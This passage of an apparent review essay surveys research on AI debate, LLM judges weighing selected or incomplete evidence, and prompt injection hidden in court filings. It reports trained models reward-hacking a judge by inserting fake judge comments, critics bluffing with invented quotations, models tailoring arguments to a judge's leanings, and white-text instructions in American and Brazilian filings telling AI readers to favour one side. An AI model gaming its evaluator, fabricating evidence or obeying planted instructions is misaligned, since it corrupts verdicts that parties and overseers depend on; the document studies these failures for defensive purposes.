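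Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one a model rated most convincing. This made the LLM judge more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training models to win debates also made the judge more accurate.

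Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine kinds of question. In three of them, the debaters had an article that the LLM judge could not see, and debate helped every judge except the weakest. But every judge did best when given the article. So an assessor that can read the source should do so, even if the debaters are cleverer.

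In the other six, which included mathematics, coding and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy, but it was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, hearing a debate made it less accurate on the text-only questions.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the gains from debate come from finding evidence rather than from checking it better. A well-chosen quote gives a judge that cannot see the article a fact it lacks. If the judge already has all the facts, the debaters can only help it work out what those facts imply, and this is harder when the judge cannot follow the argument.

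Debate's advantage over consultancy is also less impressive than it sounds, because the consultant in these comparisons had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore separately examined cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen. The judge believed the consultant about as often when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. In the matching debates, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

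### A critic who checks a visible answer

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps when nothing is hidden, using a fairer form of consultancy as the comparison. In the debate version, one model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem, and a second model, the critic, reads it and decides whether it agrees. Both then argue for their positions, and a weaker LLM judge decides whether the solution is right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. Neither version requires a model to argue for a position it would reject.

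The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a rule from examples and produce the correct grid. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

The table shows how many points debate added compared with consultancy. The last two columns show, for correct verdicts only, how often the judge worked through the problem itself.

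| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

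The last two gains are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 14-point gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, because the judge then performed better in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable figure.

Debate helped mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected about the same share of right solutions. A good critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that makes the program fail or an example grid that does not fit the proposed rule. On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not match the results of debate, so the benefit did not come just from running another model.

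Both conditions described earlier held in the successful pairings: the critic classified solutions better than the unaided judge, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the other pairings. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in most of its correct consultancy verdicts, but once a critic had given an opinion, it did so in fewer than a third and mostly stopped checking either side.

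Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general law. Because both conditions failed in the same pairings, the experiment cannot show whether one matters more. The three successful pairings were also the most capable ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account that adds mathematics problems, describes the result as a threshold in the judge's ability. This may be the same finding in other words, since more capable judges may be more likely to check.

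In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own. Rebuttals added almost nothing; the judge gave the same verdict without them in at least 94% of cases. Most of the benefit therefore came from one opinion by a better-informed reader. Such an opinion is useful if the critic is trying to be right. The critics in this experiment could agree with the proposer, and nobody had trained them to win, so they were more like neutral experts than opposing parties.

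### What debaters learn when winning is rewarded

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied what happens when models do have an incentive to win. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an LLM judge's verdicts supply the reward used to train a model. Reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

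In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the same model plays Alice, who solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker judge, which does not change during training, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. For comparison, they also trained Alice without Bob, and trained her on the true answers, which the judge never sees.

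Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or Bob. Nobody had told her to do this, but the judge rewarded it, so training reinforced it. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Over training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

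With Bob, the judge stayed much more reliable and Alice kept most of what she had learned. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when she trained on the true answers. The two-point gain with Bob is small, and the statistics overstate its certainty because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability matters more than the gain because, when nobody has the true answers, developers cannot see when accuracy has peaked and so do not know when to stop training.

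Bob also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long answers. In early runs with no length limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. This kept the contest balanced but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

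Telling Bob to be honest did not help. His usual instructions called him an "honest broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded and behaved just like a Bob instructed to attack. This suggests that an assessor in a real dispute can predict a party's behaviour better from its incentives than from its stated duties.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Bob now relied mostly on bluffing. He invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accused her of misreading the problem, and the judge easily believed him. The judge had the solution and could have looked for the quotations, but being able to check evidence protects an assessor from fabrication only if it does the checking.

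Letting Alice reply made this weaker judge more reliable and brought Alice's accuracy close to the level she reached with the stronger judge and no reply. A reply did not help with the stronger judge, which Elasky and colleagues also found. A right of reply may therefore matter most when the critic has learned to bluff and the assessor does not check. It resembles redirect examination in court, though Alice's replies were full of capital letters and accusations against Bob.

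In a further test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever way it went. He made slow progress, although he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded directly for that. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent or too stubborn. The disclosure results for opposed parties assume an assessor that accepts proof when it sees it, and this judge did not reliably do so.

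Kenton and colleagues compare their findings with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. In that study, the proposer's answers became more accurate, but the judge got worse because the critic learned to mislead it with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues started with a model that could already solve most of the problems, and think this led Wells and colleagues to limit how long the model could reason. Kenton and colleagues' own model still had much to learn, which may explain the difference, but nobody has tested this. The two studies also agree more than their main results suggest, since Bob dominated in the DeepMind experiment too until the word limit stopped him.

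A party can also exploit a judge without training. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* describes a small test in which the proposer writes up to 20 solutions to a programming problem and submits the one that does best with the judge. A party with a copy of the assessor could rehearse in the same way before a deadline. This selection made the proposer win more often but made its answers less accurate, and adding a critic removed the effect. Selecting the critic's best draft as well brought no statistically significant improvement. The test used only ten problems, so it is weak evidence that a critic need not be trained or selected. It also conflicts with the preliminary experiments of Kenton and colleagues, in which critics who did not train alongside Alice were no better than no critic.

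### How people respond to rhetoric

The best recent evidence on human assessors comes from Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had AI debaters argue over who was guilty in four short detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers most often thought guilty. Each side gave an opening, an argument and a rebuttal, and could use only facts from the story.

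Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a known weakness in human judgement:

- **Anchoring** used information from earlier in the debate to keep the reader close to a first impression.
- **Verbosity** made the case longer.
- **Fallacies** added flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- **Jargon** added technical language with no extra substance.

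Researchers rewrote what the culprit's accuser said in some debates and what the innocent suspect's accuser said in others, to separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of being right. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and chose a suspect.

The rewriting moved verdicts towards the side with the manipulated arguments by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. A side that would win half its cases with plain arguments would win about 59% with manipulated ones. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so the study doesn't show which of them worked.

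Liu and colleagues also screened the debates before showing them to anyone. Six language models judged each debate, and a manipulation passed only if it moved at least one model in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The researchers regenerated those that failed. The 8.6 points therefore reflect manipulations that had already worked on at least one model, and a typical first attempt might have less effect. The figure is still relevant, because a party with access to a language model and time to prepare could screen its arguments in the same way.

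The 88 participants who correctly said which side was using manipulation chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing rhetoric may protect people from it. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

Participants who explained their choice by referring to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while those who gave other explanations were right 46% of the time. Liu and colleagues caution that this association does not establish that directing people's attention to physical evidence would make them more accurate. Physical evidence may, for example, have stood out more in the easier stories.

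### Speaking order

People in the same experiment were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The average, 52%, was barely better than chance, although the researchers had deliberately chosen a plausible innocent suspect.

The 22-point gap may partly reflect two easier stories, because the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. The estimate for rhetoric does not have this problem, since Liu and colleagues varied the rhetoric on both sides in every story.

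Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that the side that spoke second had an advantage. They ran debates between four language models on 145 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, with a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings. The second speaker could answer everything the first had said, but the first had no chance to reply to the second's last speech.

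In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy between debates where the sides took turns and debates where they wrote at the same time. This does not contradict Carro and colleagues, because average accuracy can stay the same even when speaking order decides individual cases. Suppose that speaking second adds ten percentage points to a side's chance of winning. If the side with the correct answer speaks second in half the debates, it gains ten points in those and loses ten in the rest, so the bias doesn't show up in the average.

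Having both sides write at the same time removes the advantage of the last word, but a judge may still favour whichever text it reads first. Khan and colleagues therefore showed their LLM judges each debate twice, with the order reversed the second time. An operator could do the same with two parties' written submissions, which would take one more reading and show whether the case was close enough for the order to change the verdict.

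### Whether debaters argue better for what they believe

Debate rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In most experiments, a debater counts as lying if it defends the answer the researchers marked as wrong, even if it thinks that answer is right. Carro and colleagues tried to measure what the models believed. They asked each model the same question five times, then rephrased it, and kept only the questions on which none of the four models changed its answer. They acknowledge that this is a modest test of belief.

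All four models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had given earlier. But when Carro and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, compare individual arguments without telling it who wrote them, it preferred those that went against the writer's own position. It rated these arguments clearer and more relevant, and they also tended to cite more evidence. An assessor who scores the quality of each argument could therefore reach a different verdict from one who judges which side was more convincing.

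Carro and colleagues think the persuasiveness result supports the hope behind debate, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. Their judge chose the same side of a given question in 78% to 86% of its verdicts, whoever was arguing, which suggests that it often had a view already. If the debaters and the judge tended to share opinions, perhaps because their developers trained them in similar ways, a debater would win more often when defending its own view because the judge agreed with it. The questions also have no known answers, so the result cannot show that the truth has an advantage.

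When the researchers told a model that the judge disagreed with it, the model often chose to argue for the judge's side instead of its own. Models rarely switched sides when they had no information about the judge. A party that learns an assessor's leanings may tailor its case to them in the same way, which is a reason to be careful about publishing those leanings.

### Who chooses the evidence

Most of these experiments vary who argues or how they argue, but keep the rules for choosing evidence the same. In the detective debates, for instance, each opening used facts that the researchers had picked to favour that speaker's side. Every participant saw facts selected this way, so the study cannot measure how the selection affected the verdicts.

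*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* directly varies how the evidence is selected. A small image, such as a handwritten digit, is divided into 36 squares, and the judge, a simple image classifier, sees only four of them. In the consultancy version, an agent that can see the whole image names a digit and picks the four squares that best support it. In one debate version, the agent picks two squares and an opponent picks two to undermine the claim. The agent names whichever digit is most likely to convince the judge, whether or not it is correct.

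The judge first learned to interpret randomly chosen squares and did not adapt when the agents began choosing them. As an agent with no opponent got better at searching, its accuracy in naming the true answer fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. With an opponent, the agent's accuracy stayed within about four points of where it began. The opponent therefore protected a judge that treated selected evidence as a random sample, much as the theory of two opposed parties predicts.

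In another test, the judge trained on evidence chosen the same way as the evidence it would later see. The table shows its accuracy on handwritten digits when it saw the squares but not the agent's claim.

| Who chose the four squares | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody (random) | 61% |
| One agent | 96% |
| An agent and an opponent, two squares each | 92% |

A judge that had learned how the agent chose did far better with hand-picked squares than with random ones, and adding an opponent did not improve its results further. When the judge could also see which digit the agent had named, consultancy was 94% accurate and this form of debate was 93% accurate. This fits Milgrom and Roberts's conclusion that competition matters less when the assessor is sophisticated. Either an opponent or experience of how that kind of party selects evidence may therefore help an assessor handle selected evidence.

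The lone agent could name any digit, so it had more freedom than a party to a dispute. The true digit is usually the easiest to support, so the agent's interests often matched the judge's. A builder who wants to be paid cannot switch to the owner's side when the evidence favours the owner. Four squares of a digit are also much simpler than a contract file, and few assessors could train on thousands of past cases with known answers.

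In all these experiments, both debaters saw the same material. Khan and colleagues gave both of them the whole story, and both agents in the image experiment saw every square. None of the studies tests a case like the contractor's, where only one side has the damaging letter. A researcher could adapt the story experiment by giving one decisive passage to only one debater and varying how often such a passage exists. The researcher could then compare the assessor's verdicts when neither debater presents such a passage with what it should infer from silence.

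## How language models judge selected evidence

An LLM judge reading a one-sided file may not notice that something is missing, or it may notice a problem but ignore it in the verdict. The verdicts it can choose from may also not include one that expresses doubt. These failures need different remedies, but a wrong verdict alone does not show which of them occurred.

### Allowing for a source's motives

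A sceptical assessor has to consider why someone is telling it something. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on whether language models do this. In the first, a model estimated how many more blue dots than yellow ones a noisy picture contained, then saw a number that was either another player's advice or that player's own answer, which the model had "spied" on. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved further towards spied answers than towards advice, and were more influenced when the players were cooperating than when competing.

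The second experiment used recommendations about finance, property and medicine. The speaker might be a stranger or a friend, and might earn nothing or a large commission. Wu and colleagues compared the models with a rational listener who assumes that the speaker cares about

λ × (listener's benefit) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's benefit),

where λ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for an altruistic one. If λ is close to 0 and the commission is large, the speaker would recommend a good product and a bad one alike, so the recommendation is cheap talk.

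The researchers asked each model to rate how trustworthy each speaker was and how attractive each payment was, then used the ratings in the formula to predict how much the recommendations would influence the model. The correlation between predicted and actual influence was 0.79 to 0.91 for four large models without built-in step-by-step reasoning. Among reasoning models, it was about 0.7 for o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

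A high correlation means that a model discounted some speakers more than others in a sensible pattern, but the discounts may still have been too small, as people's were in disclosure experiments.

The third experiment used 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Asking the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them in all twelve combinations of model and prompt, but the highest was only 0.31. Correlations were generally higher for short transcripts than for long ones. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a model to read a long contract file, though all the models tested date from early 2025 or before.

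### Following advice that the model can tell is bad

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best marketplace listing without falling for a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 played an adviser that knew the right answer and tried either to help or to mislead the models, but they did not know which.

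The table shows the approximate share of tasks that the models solved on average. Without any advice, they solved 71%.

| Protection | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning that the advice may be manipulative | 49% | 76% |
| "Vigilance harness" | 67% | 74% |

The models could usually tell good advice from bad when asked. Robinson and colleagues had them rate the recommended action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), and the ratings averaged −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The researchers conclude that the models failed because they trusted the adviser naively, not because they could not evaluate the advice.

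The harness makes the model use its own evaluation. The model chooses an action in one query without seeing the advice, and in another it rates the recommended action without seeing the adviser's argument for it. A formula then combines this choice and rating with a running estimate of how helpful the adviser is.

With the harness, the models in Robinson and colleagues' study solved an average of 67% or 74% of tasks, close to the 71% they solved with no adviser, so ignoring the adviser would have worked about as well. This casts doubt on the paper's claim that the harness largely keeps the benefit of good advice. An assessor could ignore a party that offers only talk, but if it ignored the parties' documents, it would have nothing to base a decision on. The study used only 24 tasks, so the exact figures may differ in a larger study.

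### Not noticing an omission

Language models seem to have particular difficulty with omissions, which, unlike bad advice, leave no text to examine.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation company Composo studied language model judges that check medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. They paired accurate notes with copies containing one error and counted how often a judge gave the flawed copy a lower score. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%. Across eight versions of the judge, the figure was 79% to 94% when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

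These judges had the full transcript and could have found every omission, but they ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off and may do better with it on. Asking whether anything was missing, changing the wording and taking several votes did not make them useful for judging single notes. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. One version of this method caught 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3% of the accurate ones. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%.

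An arbitrator has no transcript of everything the parties know. The closest equivalent would be to list, before reading the file, the documents a builder in this position would normally have, such as invoices, permits and dated photographs. The arbitrator could then check for each item and ask for anything missing, but would still need to estimate how often honest builders lack each one.

A more capable judge does not make up for missing material. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 claims. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims, was 57% to 59% without the source document and 78% to 80% with it.

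Adding more readers does not help much either if they all read the same selection. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) showed models true posts chosen and arranged to suggest rumours the posts did not establish. Twelve of 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, the posts reported that a police officer was present when an attack began and later that he had died, and a model concluded that he was the first victim. Acceptance stayed above 50% when the researchers took a majority vote of five readers or had another model review the readers' reports.

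### Seeing a conflict and taking a side anyway

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested judges with no evidence missing. The experiments used AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence gathered by human annotators. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The last two verdicts are non-directional, since they favour neither side.

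One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence was that they do not in healthy people, with a qualification for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The dataset labels this evidence as conflicting, but a panel of three models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%.

The panel took a side on 28 of the 150 claims with this label (18.7%). Xu then tested four newer models individually. The table shows how often each model took a side under detailed instructions and under neutral instructions that only named and briefly explained the four verdicts. In a separate test, the judge listed the evidence for and against the claim before giving a verdict. The last column shows the share of wrongly one-sided verdicts where the judge had listed evidence against its verdict.

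| Judge | Took a side, detailed instructions | Took a side, neutral instructions | Had listed opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59% | 13 of 37 |

The detailed instructions strongly favoured the "conflicting" verdict. They listed four situations that called for it, prohibited treating a mixed case as a refutation, and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". An operator who only adds "conflicting" as an option on a form should expect results closer to those in the neutral column.

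Xu also asked the judges, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. Both had to quote a supporting passage and a refuting one. They rarely answered yes when the evidence was one-sided. Xu draws no conclusion about the other two judges, because they often failed this question even on claims they had called conflicting.

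A direct question may draw the judge's attention to a conflict that played no part in its original verdict. The lists are stronger evidence because the judge's own list was in its context when it gave the verdict. Most of these errors by the two proprietary models therefore look like failures to act on a conflict they could detect. The cause is less clear for the two open-weight models.

The problem also occurs when there is too little evidence. On 35 such claims, the four judges took a side between 9% and 29% of the time. An assessor with this habit will rule for a party when the evidence should have left the question open.

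### What the remedies cost

Xu tried several ways to stop the original panel from taking a side. The table gives the results for the 150 conflicting claims and for 100 claims where the evidence pointed one way.

| Rule | Sides taken on 150 conflicting claims | Correct verdicts on 100 one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 28 | 78 |
| No side if any judge says "conflicting" | 15 | 67 |
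| No side if average confidence is below 90% | 16 | 65 |
| Veto by a model that checks each part of the claim | 15 | 65 |
| The same veto, plus a confidence threshold of 85% | 13 | 64 |

Each rule prevents about half of the unwarranted verdicts but loses more than a tenth of the correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the evidence conflicts. In AVeriTeC's development set, 38 of 500 claims have the conflicting label and 427 are one-sided. At the rates in the table, the second rule would prevent about 3 unwarranted verdicts there and lose about 47 correct ones. Such a rule makes sense if a human can review the undecided cases, or if a wrong verdict is much worse than none.

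Confidence is a poor way to screen out errors because the panel's average confidence was 90% when it wrongly took a side and 93% when it was right. Voting also hid some useful disagreement. In 13 of the 27 errors with a complete set of votes, two judges outvoted a third that had taken neither side.

Requiring models to list the evidence on both sides before deciding helped three of the four newer ones, but not Mistral Small 4. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer unwarranted verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence, but falsely reported a conflict on 11 more claims with one-sided evidence. Much of the apparent improvement came from answering "conflicting" more often, whether or not the evidence conflicted.

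All these figures depend on the dataset's labels, which may not be reliable. Xu had two people review 20 claims as a trial, and they agreed on only 10. One thought three claims should keep a "conflicting" verdict and the other chose two, with none in common. Xu did not complete the full review. Some of the judges' supposed errors, possibly including the face mask verdict, may therefore be reasonable readings.

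Xu also ran gpt-oss-120b through a second hosting service, with the same prompt and claims, and the model's verdict changed on 22% of the claims. An operator who wants to commit to an assessor in advance would have to specify the hosting service as well as the model and the prompt.

### Trusting a record with gaps

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested what happens when an official-looking record leaves something out. They used internet technical standards, which later standards sometimes replace. A language model judge had to check an answer that cited an old standard as current. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, but the researchers had removed any sentence in the abstracts that announced the replacement.

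In most versions, the researchers also gave the judge a line from a record of replacements. They randomly deleted half of the 48 replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed 24 of the old standards as "in force". They counted an error as caught only if the judge's output stated that a later document had replaced the cited one. The table shows how many of these 24 errors each judge caught.

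| Judge | Documents only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Under the "in force" line, the judges missed 77 errors, and in 75 of those cases they raised no objection at all. The phrase "no replacement recorded" was literally true, but it did not restore the number of errors caught. A second random choice of deletions gave similar results, although half of the deleted entries were the same as in the first.

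Whether the judges reasoned badly depends on how complete they should have assumed the record to be. Suppose the documents make a judge 90% confident that a standard has been replaced, but the record doesn't list the replacement. If the record lists only half of all replacements, the missing entry has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, and the judge should still be 82% confident. If the record lists 99% of them, the ratio is 0.01 and the judge should be only 8% confident. Estimating the record's completeness poses the same difficulty as estimating how often a silent party has a document to hide. Nobody had told the judges about the gaps, and Shah and colleagues accept that trusting the record was defensible.

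The warning restored most of the lost correct detections for three judges, though the change was statistically significant only for Gemini and GPT-5.5. It also brought back false alarms. Of 48 older standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced, GPT-5.5 wrongly called 8 replaced when it saw only the documents, none when it also had the record, and 8 again after the warning. For Gemini, the figures were 6, 0 and 6.

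Shah and colleagues think this shows the judges switching from the record to the documents instead of weighing the two. They may be right, but the false alarms do not establish it, because the record listed these standards as "in force" too. Even an ideal assessor would have trusted that entry less after the warning and objected to more of these standards. A warning with a rough estimate of how much was missing would make it easier to tell whether a judge was weighing the evidence properly.

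Labels of this kind do not always work. In a different setting, *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) found that models relied on a claim even when a label named its speaker and marked the claim as unverified.

The deletions were random, but a party that controlled a record would remove the entries that hurt its case. If it removed all of them, the record would contain no mention of a replacement whether or not one existed. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, so the lack of a mention should not reassure the assessor at all.

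### When no verdict expresses doubt

Some apparent overconfidence comes from the limited answers a judge is allowed to give. Xu's panel could at first answer only "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information", and it took a side on 89% of the conflicting claims. After Xu added "conflicting" as an option, that figure fell to 18.7%. No other remedy Xu tried on the panel made nearly as much difference.

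Shah and colleagues also gave their judges an option to report that the record and the documents disagreed. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors, which suggests that it had often detected the conflict earlier but had no suitable way to report it. GPT-5.5 used the option twice, Gemma three times and Claude never, so its earlier absence does not explain why these models had not reported the conflicts.

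Models may also answer when they should decline to. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at abstaining when they should. It also cites Yang and colleagues, who found that models given incomplete requests silently filled in the missing facts 41% of the time.

Many disputes need a winner, so an arbitrator cannot just answer "conflicting". The arbitrator could still report whether the evidence settles the question, and if it does not, the burden of proof could determine who loses. This would keep weak evidence from looking strong. Where a verdict that favors neither side does end the case, a party may benefit from making the evidence look mixed. For example, an owner who keeps the money unless the builder wins has a reason to submit just enough contrary evidence to get that verdict.

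### The experiment that is missing

A literature search found no experiment in which two opposed parties could withhold genuine documents from an LLM judge, though one may exist.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, come closest to testing what a language model infers when opposing parties withhold evidence. They turned trials from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, into a game between a prosecutor and a court played by a language model. Without special instructions, the larger models changed their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and the order of the evidence had only a limited effect. But no party opposed the prosecutor, and the court eventually saw all the evidence. The persuasion problems that Lin and colleagues gave to five models did not test inferences about withheld evidence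 from opposing parties either.

The earlier example of 200 disputes, where silence from both parties leaves A with a one-in-six chance, would make a simple test. Researchers could first tell the judge how often each party finds the decisive document, then present the same dispute in an ordinary case file and have the judge estimate those rates. A model might pass the first version and fail the second, much as the models in Wu and colleagues' study did well on short scenarios and badly on real advertisements.

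## Instructions hidden in submitted documents

A party that uses prompt injection is trying to change how the assessor decides, whereas one that withholds a letter or commissions an easy test is trying to change what the assessor believes about the case. Suppose a builder's file contains an instruction for any AI reader to allow the claim, in text too faint for a person to see. The instruction helps the builder only if the assessor obeys it, because it is not evidence that the builder finished the work.

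Sceptical inference gives no protection against hidden instructions. An operator can tell an LLM judge to count a missing permit against the builder, but the builder can submit a document with a hidden instruction to ignore that rule. The opposing party may not help either, because it cannot answer an instruction it has not seen. The closest human parallel is a forged memo from the arbitrator's employer, which, unlike a bribe, would mislead the arbitrator about what the job is.

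### Why language models are exposed

An LLM judge receives its operator's instructions and the parties' documents as text, which software usually joins into one long string before the model reads it. Developers train models to follow instructions, so a model also has to learn to follow the operator's instructions and not those in the parties' documents. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, compares the model to a handwriting expert who finds a note among the pages telling the expert to certify the signature. A human expert would ask who put the note there, but a model may just do what it says.

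The model also reads a different document from the one a person sees. As Sagin explains, most systems extract the characters stored in a file and largely ignore their colour, size and position, so white letters on a white page reach the model like any others. This could affect a lot of text. In Brazil, for example, a national repository of court records held about 144 million cases and 3.6 billion documents in 2023, all as plain text for use with AI.

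Hidden instructions are harder to identify in judging because honest submissions also contain requests. Litigants ask the court to allow their claims, and grant applicants explain why they deserve a high score. An LLM judge therefore cannot treat every sentence that recommends a verdict as an attack. It has to weigh the reasons a party gives and ignore any orders.

### Cases in American and Brazilian courts

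In July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed a motion in a Connecticut court containing hidden text in tiny white type. The text was an instruction for any AI model reading the motion to agree with it and help reverse a clerk's earlier ruling against the plaintiff. Bush and Gray (2026) report in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space while reading the filings on paper. They believe his decision in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* is the first in the United States to punish such an attempt against a court.

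Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the order of 6 August. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text had no effect on any ruling, but Spader held that "the wrong lies in the attempt". He compared the hidden text to a private communication with the decision-maker that the other side cannot hear or answer. The plaintiff kept hiding messages after the court ordered him to explain himself, including one on the morning of the hearing.

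The plaintiff called the original text an audit of the court's AI systems and the later messages a joke. According to *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026), he argued that either the court used no AI and nobody would find the text, or an AI system would encounter it and confirm that the court used one. But if such a system had obeyed the text, it would also have given his motion a favourable review, so the argument does not distinguish an audit from an attack. Spader did not find the explanation credible.

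Spader withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically but let the lawsuit continue. QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026) reports that the plaintiff must now file everything on paper and in person. Spader called this "the narrowest measure that reliably addresses the conduct". Paper filing is also a technical remedy, because a scan of a printed page contains little that a person could not see.

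Spader cited a Brazilian decision in support. Sagin describes in detail Brazil's first publicly known ruling of this kind, which a labour court in Parauapebas issued on 12 May 2026. Two lawyers had filed an ordinary employment claim worth about R$842,500. It contained instructions in white text for AI systems to contest the claim only superficially and not challenge its documents.

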